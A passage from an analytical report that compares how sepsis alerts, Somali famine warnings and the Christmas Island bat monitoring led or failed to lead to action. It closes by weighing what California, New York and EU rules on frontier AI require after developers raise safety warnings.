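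Roy Adams and colleagues published the main study of the system's effects in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. The system monitored 590,736 patients, and the analysis covered the 6,877 with sepsis who had set off an alert before anyone gave them antibiotics (*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*). Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a doctor or nurse responded to the alert within three hours than when nobody did (*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*). Among patients the system had also flagged as high risk, the difference was 4.5 points. Several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which markets the system (Medical Xpress, 2022).

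The TREWS study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because nobody randomly assigned patients to get a fast response. In an invented example, half of the patients have obvious sepsis and a 10 percent chance of dying, and the other half have confusing symptoms and a 20 percent chance. Staff respond quickly to 80 percent of the obvious cases and 40 percent of the confusing ones, but the speed of the response has no effect on survival.

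| | Obvious cases | Confusing cases | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast response | 80 | 40 | 8 + 8 | 13.3% |
| Slow response | 20 | 60 | 2 + 12 | 17.5% |

Patients with a fast response appear to do 4.2 points better, which is more than the difference Adams and colleagues found. Bias could also make a fast response look less helpful than it is, if staff hurry to the patients who look closest to death. Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences they could find in the records, but these are unlikely to show how obvious a case looked to the nurse or how busy the ward was.

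The study also addresses a narrower question than SCREEN. Every patient in the comparison had set off an alert, so the study estimates the benefit of responding quickly to an alert rather than the benefit of having one. Some of the doctors who responded quickly might have spotted the sepsis just as quickly without the alert.

### Smaller trials and the pooled evidence

Several smaller trials found no benefit. In a medical intensive care unit, a trial with 442 patients found that electronic screening made no difference to how soon patients got new antibiotics, how much fluid they received, how long they stayed or how many died. A second trial, with 417 patients in medical and surgical intensive care, tested a tool designed to help staff assess and treat sepsis. The tool did not speed up the recommended care or reduce deaths. Randomised trials of alerts for general deterioration on ordinary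 wards also had disappointing results.

One reason may be that intensive care staff already watch their patients closely. By Howard's rule, an alert is worth nothing to a nurse who has already seen the same readings and would have acted anyway. Staff on the SCREEN wards recorded vital signs only every four hours, so an alert could add more information. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because another trial in two intensive care units reported shorter stays and fewer deaths when a machine-learning algorithm supplemented a simpler alert.

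Two trials in emergency care did find faster treatment. In one, with 598 patients, the hospital's software flagged possible sepsis and automatically notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent 24.1 of the following 28 days alive and out of hospital instead of 22.5. In the other, at a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60 to 68 percent. The median time fell only from 50 to 46 minutes, because most patients there were already treated quickly.

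In *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*, Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025) pooled seven randomised trials with 3,409 sepsis patients. The odds of death were 16 percent lower with an alert, but the confidence interval ran from 40 percent lower to 18 percent higher. They rated the evidence as weak and concluded that it did not justify recommending sepsis screening. Their search ended in June 2024, six months before SCREEN came out.

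The pooled estimate is almost the same as SCREEN's, so the two do not really conflict. The smaller trials had too few patients to distinguish a useful alert from a useless one. But in the four pooled trials that measured time to antibiotics, patients with an alert got them only about five minutes sooner. If each hour of delay raises mortality by 4 percent, as the research mentioned earlier suggests, five minutes would change it by about 0.3 percent. To reduce deaths by 16 percent, such an alert would have to help in some other way.

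Reviews that include weaker kinds of study are more favourable to alerts. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a statistically significant 19 percent lower risk of death. This figure is probably too high, because studies that compare a hospital before and after it introduced an alert can have the same problem with milder cases as the Saudi project.

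### What separates the successes from the failures

Most of the alerts with better results required a particular person to respond. In SCREEN, nurses and doctors had to answer each alert, and their managers could see whether they had. In the pharmacist trial, the alert also went to a pharmacist, whose job was to supply the drug. MERIT, by contrast, relied on ward staff to decide whether a patient was sick enough to call a team, and after the first four months the researchers left each hospital to maintain the system as it saw fit.

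Response rates vary widely. Staff assessed 89 percent of TREWS alerts, but at one large health system they acknowledged only 13 percent of alerts from Epic's model in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The article attributes much of the difference to the clinicians who helped design TREWS, but notes that the two systems also differed in their data, their definition of sepsis and the support hospitals gave them. The accuracy of TREWS must have helped too, because it is easier to insist that staff answer every alert when more than a third of them are real.

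None of this proves that the response made the difference. No large trial has randomly assigned some hospitals to an alert and others to the same alert with a dedicated team. Most research tests the two together. Of the 17 studies of screening by hand in *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients*, 11 introduced it along with other changes, such as a new treatment protocol, and six tested it alone. A planned response is also not necessarily enough, since the hospitals in MERIT had one and staff often did not use it.

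SCREEN specified only who had to look at the patient and how soon, and left the rest to their judgement, which may be its most useful detail for AI developers. A developer could adopt a similar rule for capability alarms without knowing which safeguards it will eventually need, and OpenAI's 30-minute limit for investigating alerts about its own models already resembles it. But the Saudi doctors could use their judgement because they already had a treatment for sepsis and needed only to start it sooner. When nobody knows a remedy, a rule like SCREEN's can ensure that the right people look at the problem quickly, but they may have no way to fix it.

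## Famine warnings in Somalia

In 2011 aid agencies knew how to keep the drought in southern Somalia from causing a famine, and they had almost a year of accurate warnings. They could have bought livestock from herders before the animals weakened, given families cash and treated malnourished children. But neither the agencies nor the governments that funded them were required to do any of this when a warning came, and most of the money arrived after the famine had begun.

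### From failed rains to a forecast

Two organisations produced the main warnings. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) began in 1985 as a project of the American aid agency USAID and has provided guidance for relief efforts ever since, according to *Recognizing the Famine Early Warning Systems Network*. Its partner, the Food Security and Nutrition Analysis Unit, is part of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and focuses on Somalia.

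Analysts can forecast famine because it develops slowly. Poor rains lead to a poor harvest, food prices rise, and families sell their animals and then run out of things to sell. Analysts track rainfall, vegetation, crops, prices and health, and researchers survey households about malnutrition and recent deaths. One useful measure is how much grain a labourer can buy with a day's wage. In the Bay region, the price of red sorghum rose 240 percent between June 2010 and June 2011, according to ReliefWeb's *Study suggests 258,000 Somalis died due to severe food insecurity*. A labourer whose pay had not changed could buy less than a third as much sorghum as a year earlier.

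The two organisations report their findings on an international scale of food insecurity, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, which has five phases. The third is "Crisis", the fourth "Emergency" and the fifth famine. The Feinstein International Center's *Do Famine Declarations Really Lead to Increased Funding?*, published in 2023, sets out the three conditions for declaring a famine:

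- at least 20 percent of people have effectively no access to food
- at least 30 percent of children under five are acutely malnourished
- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day

The last condition means that the strongest warning comes late. In a region of a million people, it requires 200 deaths a day, or about 6,000 a month. *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia* (Checchi and Robinson, 2013) estimates that without the emergency the rate would have been 0.5 to 0.8 deaths per 10,000 people per day, or 50 to 80 deaths a day in such a region. So by the time the region qualifies as being in famine, an extra 120 to 150 people are dying each day. The surveys also cover deaths over the previous three months, so they understate the current rate when deaths are rising.

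OpenAI's lagging indicator for self-improving AI has the same weakness. But famine analysts can also issue weaker warnings earlier. They now warn of a "risk of famine" when famine is plausible, and publish a "famine projection" when famine is the most likely outcome three or four months ahead.

### August 2010 to July 2011

FEWS NET first warned of drought in August 2010. ENN, a nutrition network, quotes a December warning that "preemptive action" was needed to protect livelihoods and avoid a more expensive emergency later. Agencies met in February 2011 to plan for different scenarios. On 15 March, FEWS NET warned of "localised famine conditions" in the south if its worst-case assumptions came true. It added that even average rains would leave food critically short until May or June.

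According to *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, a study for the British institute Chatham House (Bailey, 2012), the two organisations had issued 78 bulletins and given more than 50 briefings by July. The worst case came true, and on 20 July the UN declared a famine in two regions. It added four more areas over the next two months.

Until the declaration, the warnings had no visible effect on funding. By 20 July, donors had given $309 million to the UN's 2011 appeal for Somalia. A month later the total was $625 million, so they had given more in that month than in the previous seven. Figures from the Feinstein International Center, which count aid differently, show aid averaging about $23 million a month from March to June and $257 million from July to October. Bailey found that the amount the agencies asked for also stayed flat until the declaration.

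Checchi and Robinson estimate that 258,000 more people died than normal between October 2010 and April 2012, about half of them children under five. They combined 205 household surveys with a statistical model that estimated deaths for the places and months without a survey. Their two other ways of estimating normal mortality gave lower totals, and the full range is 143,000 to 273,000. They warn that their margins of error are probably too narrow.

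According to Devex's *Are slow famine declarations costing lives?*, about half of the victims had died before the declaration. Excess deaths had begun in October 2010, two months after the first warning and five months before the March alert. That date is uncertain because few surveys covered the period before May 2011, and two of the three methods put the start in December. Still, the date suggests that even a prompt response to the March alert would have been too late for some people. It could have helped many more, since deaths did not pass 20,000 a month until May.

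### Why the donors waited

Christopher Hillbruner of FEWS NET and Grainne Moloney of the Somali unit reviewed their own warnings in *When early warning is not enough* (2012). They judged the warnings unusually good in timing, quantity and quality, and concluded that preventable emergencies would continue as long as nobody had an incentive to act early. They had an interest in defending their forecasts, but outside reviewers reached much the same view.

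Bailey interviewed 30 people from donors, aid agencies and warning organisations to find out what those incentives were. In his longer 2013 Chatham House report, *Managing Famine Risk*, he writes that an official who waits for certainty risks little, while one who pays for early action against a crisis that never comes has wasted taxpayers' money, and everyone can see who did it. If early action succeeds, it may be impossible to prove that it prevented a crisis. Donors also hope that another donor will pay first. Newspapers and television could add pressure, but they rely on pictures of suffering, which do not exist until it is too late for prevention.

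Years of bad news had also made the warnings easier to ignore. One aid worker told Bailey that "the map of Somalia is painted red every year". Hillbruner told the Associated Press, as quoted in The Week's *How famine killed 133,000 kids in Somalia*, that the world had become used to levels of hunger there that it would not accept elsewhere. This resembles alarm fatigue in hospitals, except that the earlier alarms were not false, since Somalia had been in an emergency for years.

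Some donors could point to disagreement among the forecasts, because a few warning systems had issued less urgent ones. Bailey thinks the overall signal was clear enough and that officials used the differences as an "escape hatch".

The second explanation for the delay is counter-terrorism. The Islamist group al-Shabaab controlled the areas where the famine struck, and the United States classed it as a terrorist organisation. Under American law, aid workers could face up to 15 years in prison if al-Shabaab captured their supplies. Aid to southern and central Somalia fell by half between 2008 and 2011. Donors put keeping aid away from al-Shabaab ahead of preventing a famine, so the delay was partly a matter of policy.

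American officials and agencies spent months negotiating an exemption from these rules, and they happened to finish at about the time of the declaration. Some of the rise in funding might therefore have come in July even without the declaration.

Access was the third obstacle. Seal and Bailey (2013) explain in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* that the World Food Programme, the UN agency responsible for food aid, left the area in January 2010 after attacks on its staff and reports that armed groups were taking its food. Al-Shabaab then banned it from returning. No one made a plan to replace it, although it was still officially the provider of last resort. Al-Shabaab let some organisations keep working, including the Red Cross, Médecins Sans Frontières and Islamic charities, so more money in the spring could have reached some people, though probably not all.

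Finally, no donor had agreed on a trigger for responding. Bailey found that in some agencies staff did not know who was supposed to decide on a response, and nobody recorded whether anyone had decided. Some field staff forwarded a warning by email and considered their duty done.

The same drought struck Kenya and Ethiopia, which al-Shabaab did not govern, yet Bailey found that accurate warnings failed to produce enough early action there too. Donors had also ignored predictions of a food crisis in Niger in 2005. Poor incentives and the lack of a trigger therefore seem sufficient to cause a delay. The war and the counter-terrorism rules probably explain why the delay in Somalia was so long and so deadly. A binding promise to release money on the March alert would have addressed the poor incentives and the missing trigger, but agencies would still have needed legal protection and access to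 the areas al-Shabaab governed.

### The responses of 2017 and 2022

Donors moved sooner in the next two droughts. In January 2017 analysts projected a famine in Somalia, and aid nearly tripled over the following months. Refugees International's *We Were Warned* attributes this to a "No Regret" approach that donors and agencies adopted after 2011, which let field offices make important decisions quickly. In 2022 the largest increase in aid followed an April warning of a risk of famine, which is a weaker alarm than a projection. Neither drought led to a declared famine.

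| | 2011 | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm before the main rise in aid | Declaration | Projection | Risk of famine |
| Aid in the four months before | $94 million | $202 million | $366 million |
| Aid in the four months from the alarm | $1,028 million | $570 million | $1,107 million |
| Estimated excess deaths | 258,000 | 44,700 | 71,100 |
| Period of the estimate | Oct 2010 – Apr 2012 | 2017–2018 | Jan 2022 – June 2024 |

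The 2017 figure is the most likely estimate in *Retrospective estimation of mortality in Somalia, 2014-2018* (Warsame, Frison and colleagues, 2020), which also gives a pessimistic estimate of 163,800. The 2022 figure comes from UNICEF's *New study estimates that 71,000 drought-related “excess” deaths may have occurred* (2025). Deaths fell from about 2.8 percent of Somalia's growing population in the first crisis to 0.3 percent in the second and 0.4 percent in the third.

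Earlier aid does not explain the whole difference. The droughts were not equally severe, and al-Shabaab had lost territory, including the capital. The Feinstein International Center considers the extra money only part of the reason that Somalia escaped famine in 2017 and 2022. Still, there is some direct evidence that aid matters. In Checchi and Robinson's data, when food was unaffordable and aid was also absent, deaths rose much more steeply than would be expected from either problem alone.

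The improvement also depended on donors' goodwill, and donors responded more slowly in the second drought. In August 2020, FEWS NET had projected two poor seasons, and Community Jameel's *Dangerous Delay 2* argues that agencies could have acted that June or July, after the poor spring rains. The main increase in aid came almost two years later. Somalia avoided an official famine, but tens of thousands of people still died. Because the famine threshold receives so much attention, anything below it can look like success.

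Outside Somalia, alarms have had no consistent effect on aid. The Feinstein International Center lists 16 famine alarms of various strengths in six countries between 2011 and 2022. In seven cases, aid was higher in the four months beginning with the alarm than in the four months before it, and in nine it was lower. Aid more than doubled in five cases, three of them in Somalia. These are national totals, so they don't show money that agencies moved to the worst-hit districts. They can also mislead when alarms come close together. For example, aid to Somalia fell after a famine projection in August 2022 only because so much had arrived after the April warning.

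Some aid officials want faster declarations. The World Food Programme's chief economist told Devex that a new method should take hours instead of weeks. Other experts replied that the slow technical process protects declarations from politics. The Feinstein International Center warns that a lower threshold would turn every emergency into a possible famine and make it harder to tell which was worst. Its argument for acting on projections seems better, because doing so doesn't change the meaning of "famine" and gives donors several months' notice. But donors had such notice in 2011, so they also need a reason to act on it.

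### Agreeing on the money beforehand

Anticipatory action tries to supply that reason. Donors and agencies agree in advance on a trigger, a plan and the funding, so that a forecast releases the money without further political decisions. It is the humanitarian version of an if-then commitment, except that the money is already set aside.

Chatham House outlines a response that expands as the evidence of a crisis grows. After the first warning, agencies receive a small sum for joint planning. They then begin "no-regret" measures, which are useful whether or not the crisis arrives. If the rains fail, agencies receive more money to protect livelihoods, and if the rains fail again, they prepare for a full emergency. This avoids asking donors for large sums when the forecast is least certain.

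Devex's *Early humanitarian action can save lives, money, but it comes with uncertainty* reports that a new borehole in Somalia costs $75,000, while trucking in water for three months costs about $94,000, and either supplies 3,000 people. If a borehole were useless without a drought, drilling early would save money only when the chance of drought was above 80 percent. If the trucks had to run for six months at the same monthly cost, the threshold would be 40 percent. But people can use a borehole in ordinary years too, so drilling early can make sense at much lower odds.

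Ethiopia had something close to a planned response in 2011. Its Productive Safety Net Programme already gave cash or food to about 7.6 million people. It had a contingency fund worth up to 20 percent of its budget, and a larger reserve for severe crises. The government drew on that reserve during the drought to help 9.6 million people, including 6.5 million already in the programme. An evaluation cited by Chatham House found that this played a significant part in preventing starvation. The response was still imperfect, partly because the government lowered its estimates of how much food aid it needed. But the programme had staff, lists of recipients and a way to pay them before the drought began, whereas in southern Somalia the main food agency had left.

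The evidence for newer schemes, which pay out on a forecast, is less developed. In Bangladesh, agencies have given families cash four days before an expected flood, and a World Food Programme consultant told Devex that the money covers about two weeks of food. Devex describes this evidence as anecdotal and reports that donors are reluctant to pay for more because hard, long-term results are lacking. Floods are also an easier case than famine, because they arrive within days of a forecast and a single payment can help a family through the worst of one.

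A trigger can also miss a crisis. African Risk Capacity, an insurance scheme for African governments, was designed to pay out according to rainfall. Rainfall is easy to measure and hard for politicians to manipulate, but the Somali famine also had causes that rainfall data would not show, including war, rising world food prices and the withdrawal of aid. A scheme based only on rainfall could fail to pay out while people starved, or pay out in a dry year when they had enough to eat. A broader trigger would avoid more of these errors, but would need more human judgement and so give officials more room to delay. Even when a trigger works, the agreed plan may not suit the crisis.

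### The American cuts of 2025

In early 2025 the American government froze most of its foreign aid, and FEWS NET stopped publishing for several months. The government later closed USAID, which had provided the largest increase in aid to Somalia in 2022.

Donors do not ignore every forecast, so losing FEWS NET for a few months can matter. According to the Feinstein International Center, USAID based its 2022 decision on messages from FEWS NET going back to late 2021. The warning could change that decision only because one organisation made the forecast and another had money to spend on it.

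UNICEF's representative in Somalia said in January 2025 that resources for humanitarian needs had become more limited, at a time when analysts expected 4.4 million Somalis to face crisis levels of hunger. In 2017 and 2022, donors could respond quickly partly because most kept money in reserve for unforeseen crises. If those reserves shrink, donors may be unable to act on the next warning even if they want to.

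## The Christmas Island bat and monitoring without a plan

The donors who were slow to act in Somalia knew what would help. On Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean, nobody knew why a small bat, the Christmas Island pipistrelle, was dying out, so nobody knew how to stop it. Scientists could still catch some of the bats and breed them in captivity while they looked for the cause. The government approved this in July 2009, after 15 years of surveys, and scientists recorded the last bat eight weeks later.

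### The decline from 1994 to 2009

The pipistrelle weighed about 3.5 grams, ate insects and lived only on Christmas Island. In 1984 it was common across the island, which covers 135 square kilometres. Ten years later Lindy Lumsden, a bat scientist, surveyed 42 sites and found it at only 31 percent of them. Later surveys relied mainly on electronic detectors that pick up the calls bats use to navigate. The table draws on a chronology from the Christmas Island Expert Working Group, a panel the government set up in February 2009.

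| Date | What the surveys showed | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Further decline; bats gone from the north-east | Listed the species as Endangered (2001) |
| 2004–05 | Down about 75% since 1994; extinct by 2008 if the trend continued | Adopted a recovery plan; gave A$100,000 for research into the cause |
| 2006 | Gone from more than 80% of its former range | Raised the listing to Critically Endangered |
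| 2007 | 500 to 1,000 bats left | Asked a zoo and a wildlife park about captive breeding |
| 2008 | Down 99% in 14 years | Commissioned a report on captive breeding |
| January 2009 | Probably fewer than 20 bats left | Ordered a trial with a related species (February) |

The two population estimates are rough, but they imply a fall of at least 96 percent in about two years. By early 2009, all the known survivors were roosting under one piece of bark, according to The Independent.

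The government responded to these warnings mostly by paying for more research. The *National Recovery Plan for the Christmas Island Pipistrelle* (Schulz and Lumsden, 2004) made finding the cause a main objective. The plan was expected to cost A$276,000, plus further money to deal with the main threats "when identified". When two scientific societies wrote to the environment minister in 2005, he replied that reversing the decline required identifying the threat. In 2006 the government's Threatened Species Scientific Committee wanted resources to go first to finding or stopping the cause. It added that "radical conservation action", possibly including captive breeding, might become necessary.

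Accounts differ on when scientists first called for a rescue. Martin, Nally and colleagues (2012), in *Acting fast helps avoid extinction*, write that researchers urged the minister in 2006 to capture the remaining bats, and that the government therefore lost at least three years. Woinarski, Garnett and colleagues (2017), in *The contribution of policy, law, management, research, and advocacy failings*, date the first appeal to 2008 and the formal one to January 2009. The committee's minutes from 2006 mention captive breeding only as a possibility. Counted from the formal appeal, the delay was a little over five months, although officials had known about the idea for nearly three years.

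### A cause that nobody has confirmed

Finding the cause first would have made sense if researchers had been close to identifying it. The Christmas Island Expert Working Group's *Revised Interim Report* (2009) shows how complicated the cause may have been. In the group's favoured hypothesis, people accidentally brought in scale insects, which feed on trees and secrete a sugary liquid. Yellow crazy ants, another introduced species, thrived on the liquid and killed the island's red crabs. With fewer crabs to clear the forest floor, leaf litter built up, and giant centipedes multiplied and killed bats roosting under bark.

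The group called this one of several possible explanations. Eight years after the extinction, Woinarski and colleagues still considered the cause unresolved, though they thought one or more introduced predators were most likely responsible. They also doubted that controlling the ants had helped the bats. The government had spent about A$4 million on ant control, but the bats kept declining at much the same rate. A government that waited to understand the decline before capturing any bats might therefore have waited until after they were extinct.

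### Five months to approve a rescue

On 19 January 2009 the government received Lumsden's report, written with Martin Schulz. They recommended catching the remaining bats immediately and breeding them on the island for ten years, at an estimated cost of A$4.9 million. They predicted that the species would otherwise be extinct by June.

The scientific committee discussed the proposal on 3 February and concluded that extinction in the wild was "almost inevitable", but worried that captive breeding was highly experimental and would start with very few animals. Some members also thought the money would do more good spent on the island's wildlife in general. The committee recommended a trial with a related, plentiful bat from the mainland. The trial would test methods of capture and care for three months before anyone tested breeding. Peter Garrett, the environment minister, accepted this advice.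 He said that an immediate programme carried "unacceptably high risks" and that nobody knew how to keep the bats alive for breeding.

The experts disagreed on that last point. One zoologist who had kept pipistrelles briefly in the 1980s reported that they were very hard to feed by hand. But another specialist told the working group that Australian zoos had already bred four species of insect-eating bat, and Martin and colleagues note that techniques for keeping pipistrelles had existed for 40 years.

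The bats' chance of surviving in captivity also needed to be compared with their chance in the wild. Capture was better for the species if captive breeding gave it the higher chance of survival. The committee had just put the chance in the wild close to zero, so even a poor chance in captivity was an improvement. Cost was a better reason to hesitate. Assuming a one-in-ten chance of success, the programme would have cost an average of A$49 million per species saved, or A$9.8 million assuming an even chance. A government could reasonably have decided that this was too much and let the bat go extinct. Garrett instead ordered a trial whose first results were due only weeks before the predicted extinction, and left open the possibility of a rescue afterwards.

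On 28 June the working group recommended capturing the bats "as soon as practicable", and the government agreed on 1 July. Scientific American's *Last chance to save the Christmas Island bat fails* reports that eight scientists and some volunteers then spent four weeks on the island without catching any. By August they could detect only one bat. One searcher told the Wilderness Society (2018) that he watched through night-vision goggles as it flew towards the trap, changed direction and went over the net. The last recorded call was on 26 August 2009.

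### The orange-bellied parrot

Martin and colleagues compare the bat with the orange-bellied parrot, a migratory Australian bird whose decline was also poorly understood. In March 2010 its recovery team, a group of scientists, officials and volunteers formed in 1983, finished an analysis showing that the parrot would probably be extinct in the wild within three to five years. The team decided to expand the captive population and began within a day by capturing two young birds. It had a written plan within three weeks and took in 21 more young birds during the next breeding season.

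Martin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to authority and leadership. The parrot's team combined expert knowledge with a recognised role in advising governments, and its membership was broad enough that a failure to act would have drawn public attention. The people who knew most about the bat could only write reports and letters to officials, who were free to ignore them.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison favours the parrot's team, which had an easier task. Conservationists had been breeding the parrot in captivity since 1986 and had about 170 birds by 2009, so the team was enlarging a programme that already worked. The bat's advocates were asking for a new programme with an untested species. Martin and colleagues, who included Lumsden, also drew partly on their own experience of managing the two species. They acknowledge that a brightly coloured parrot attracts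 support more easily than a tiny bat on a remote island, and that they had too few cases to separate the effect of leadership from that of the animal's appeal.

They are less convincing when they say the government avoided a decision about the bat. The government's own documents suggest that it repeatedly decided to look for the cause. That was a plan of sorts, but it set no date or population size at which the government would switch from searching to something else.

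### Triggers for action

In *Counting the books while the library burns*, Lindenmayer, Piggott and Wintle (2013) mainly propose setting such a limit. They found 34 cases in which scientists monitored a species until it disappeared from an area or from the world. In 14 of them nobody knew the cause. One was the greater glider, a marsupial that was common in an Australian national park in 2003, clearly declining by 2005 and gone by 2007. The park's monitoring programme, on which Lindenmayer worked, had not set a level of decline at which managers had to act.

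The 34 cases do not show how often monitoring fails, because Lindenmayer and colleagues looked for extinctions and did not count the monitored species that survived. Their review of 122 official Australian recovery plans for threatened animals is more informative. Only five of the plans mentioned monitoring with defined trigger points for intervention.

The pipistrelle's plan was one of the five. It called for the government to reconsider the bat's legal status once surveys confirmed a substantial decline, and in 2006 the government moved the species from Endangered to Critically Endangered. Woinarski and colleagues say that the monitoring had no triggers for remedial action. Both descriptions are fair, since the plan had a trigger and the government acted on it, but this changed only the bat's classification.

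Lindenmayer and colleagues want each trigger to come with a response that grows with the decline. A modest fall might prompt more frequent surveys, and a steep one might prompt moving some animals to captivity or a safer place. Some responses can also help identify the cause. For the glider, they suggested moving some of the park's large owls elsewhere or bringing in gliders from nearby, to find out whether owls or competition for tree hollows had caused the collapse. A plan to reintroduce gliders would have cost about US$160,000, but the park did not find the money.

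Setting the trigger is difficult because surveys are imprecise. In an example from Lindenmayer and colleagues, the best estimate is a 30 percent decline, but there could still be a 40 percent chance that the true decline exceeds 50 percent. Managers who wait for certainty will often act late, while those who respond to every bad year will take animals from populations that would have recovered. Lindenmayer and colleagues suggest percentages based on their experience and admit that these are not the best possible. They also concede that money is short and that monitoring is often the first thing cut.

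### Two lizards in captivity

Several of Christmas Island's lizards were disappearing at the same time as the bat, and again nobody was sure why. In August 2009, the month of the last pipistrelle call, Parks Australia, the agency that manages the island's national park, began catching as many of the lizards as it could. *Genomes of two Extinct-in-the-Wild reptiles from Christmas Island* reports that 66 blue-tailed skinks and 43 Lister's geckos founded the captive populations. Keepers bred them on the island and at Taronga Zoo in Sydney, so that one disaster could not destroy either species.

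*Evaluation of trial reintroductions of two extinct in the wild reptile species* (Emery, Hollanders and colleagues, 2024) reports that the last sighting of a wild blue-tailed skink was in 2010 and of a wild Lister's gecko in 2012. It is fairly clear that both species would be gone without captive breeding, although the effect of an intervention is usually hard to know. The captive populations have since grown to several thousand animals.

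The programme came too late for a third lizard, the forest skink. Staff caught only three, all females, and the last died in May 2014. Woinarski and colleagues report that the expert who knew most about the skink's decline worked for the environment department and tried to nominate it for legal protection in 2006, but a superior said not to submit the nomination.

Researchers now think the common wolf snake, which reached the island in the 1980s, was the most likely cause of the lizards' decline. Knowing this has not yet made the island safe for the lizards, because nobody has a practical way to remove the snakes from all of it. In 2018 and 2019, Emery and colleagues moved 170 skinks and 160 geckos into a fenced enclosure designed to keep predators out, which covered 2,600 square metres, or about one fifty-thousandth of the island. Both species are still classed as extinct in the wild.

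Captivity has also brought dangers. *Experimental infection of Asian house geckos with Enterococcus lacertideformus* describes two outbreaks of a fatal bacterial disease at the island's breeding centre. The first killed more than 40 geckos and ten skinks, and the second more than 30 skinks. Keepers stopped the outbreaks by killing infected animals and those that had been in contact with them.

### What a holding action needs

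Captive breeding was a holding action, a step that keeps a loss from becoming permanent while people look for a remedy. The lizard programme shows that such a step can make an alarm valuable even when nobody understands the danger. OpenAI's default pause relies on the same idea, but the lizard programme was far cheaper to prolong. At only about A$200,000 a year, its managers could afford to wait many years for an answer.

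Someone also needs the authority to start a response. Parks Australia started catching blue-tailed skinks more than four years before the government listed the species as threatened, so it did not need a formal declaration of danger. The bat's advocates needed a minister's approval, and the minister asked for more advice.

A holding action is easiest to justify when it is small and reversible. In 2007, catching 50 pipistrelles would have removed at most a tenth of the estimated population, and keepers who could not feed them could have released the survivors. By 2009, a rescue meant taking every bat anyone could find. Delay had made the step so risky, though officials saw the small number of remaining bats as a reason for caution. Even an early capture is only partly reversible, because released animals may not establish themselves. Conservationists released 264 captive-bred orange-bellied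 parrots at a former breeding site between 1994 and 2006 without creating a lasting population there.

Learning how to carry out the holding action, like searching for a cure, has to finish before the harm occurs. California condors recovered after conservationists had captured all of the roughly 27 remaining birds by 1987. Conservationists decided to capture the po'ouli, a Hawaiian songbird, when only three were left, and the attempt failed. The trial with a related bat was a sensible way to learn about capture and feeding, but it should have been run in 2006, when there were still hundreds of pipistrelles.

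Preparing a plan in advance can be cheap. The island's flying fox, a fruit-eating bat, is now its only surviving native mammal. A person involved in protecting it told the magazine *Wild* that they had spent $30,000 designing a captive programme to start "if numbers ever get low again". By Lindenmayer and colleagues' standard, such a plan should also state the population level that would trigger it.

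## Laws that require a warning and what governments can do with it

The scientists who wanted to save the Christmas Island bat could warn a minister, but they needed the minister's approval for a rescue. Governments are now arranging to receive warnings about AI. California and New York require developers to publish their thresholds and report certain incidents. A European code goes further and commits developers not to proceed when they judge a risk unacceptable. None of these rules sets out what a government must do after it receives a warning.

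### What the legal texts require

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same limits and takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

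The European Union has a binding AI Act and a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to comply with it. The code's section on catastrophic risks is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the duties the chapter covers.

| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
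| Thresholds | Developer sets and publishes them | Developer sets them and publishes them "in detail" | Developer sets measurable risk tiers; AI Office sees them in full, the public sometimes gets a summary |
| Who hears of an incident, and when | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | New office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | European AI Office, within 2 to 15 days |
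| If lives are at imminent risk | A suitable authority, within 24 hours | Same as California | No separate deadline |
| Must development or release stop? | Only if the developer's own framework requires it | Same as California | Yes, if the risk fails the developer's own criteria |
| Who can order a stop on safety grounds? | Nobody under this act | Nobody under this act | European Commission, under the AI Act |
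| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

New York prohibits large developers from operating in the state only if they fail to file a disclosure statement or to pay their share of the new office's costs. The statement covers matters such as who owns the company and whom to contact. A developer that has met both requirements may keep operating even if its model is dangerous.

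The European deadlines depend on the harm. A company has two days to report that its model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The report must include what the company has done about the incident and what it recommends the authorities do. California requires only the event's date, a short description, the reason it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

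### Promises that a state can enforce

Both American laws contain a duty to act, but each developer decides what that duty is. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can sue if it breaks its own rules. An if-then commitment in the framework, such as a promise to pause, is therefore legally binding, whereas before these laws a company that ignored one faced mainly embarrassment.

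The penalty is small, however. California's largest fine for a violation is less than one day's revenue for the smallest developer the act counts as large, since a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day. An earlier draft allowed $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A company could face several fines at once, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity, but the fine alone would rarely cost a company more than a long pause.

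Enforcing a company's own promises also gives it a reason to promise less. The attorney general can check whether a developer kept a promise such as "we will stop training until outside testers approve our safeguards", but not one as vague as "we will take appropriate measures". Companies must describe how they apply safeguards when a model crosses a threshold, but neither state sets a minimum for what those safeguards should achieve, so a company could leave its response vague without breaking the law.

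Companies can change their frameworks too. California and New York give a developer 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first alarm about the model. In principle, a company could weaken a rule after an alarm, release the model, and publish the new rule a few days later. It could not legally lie about its compliance in the meantime, and on release day it would have to summarise the steps it had taken under its framework, so an attentive reader might notice the change.

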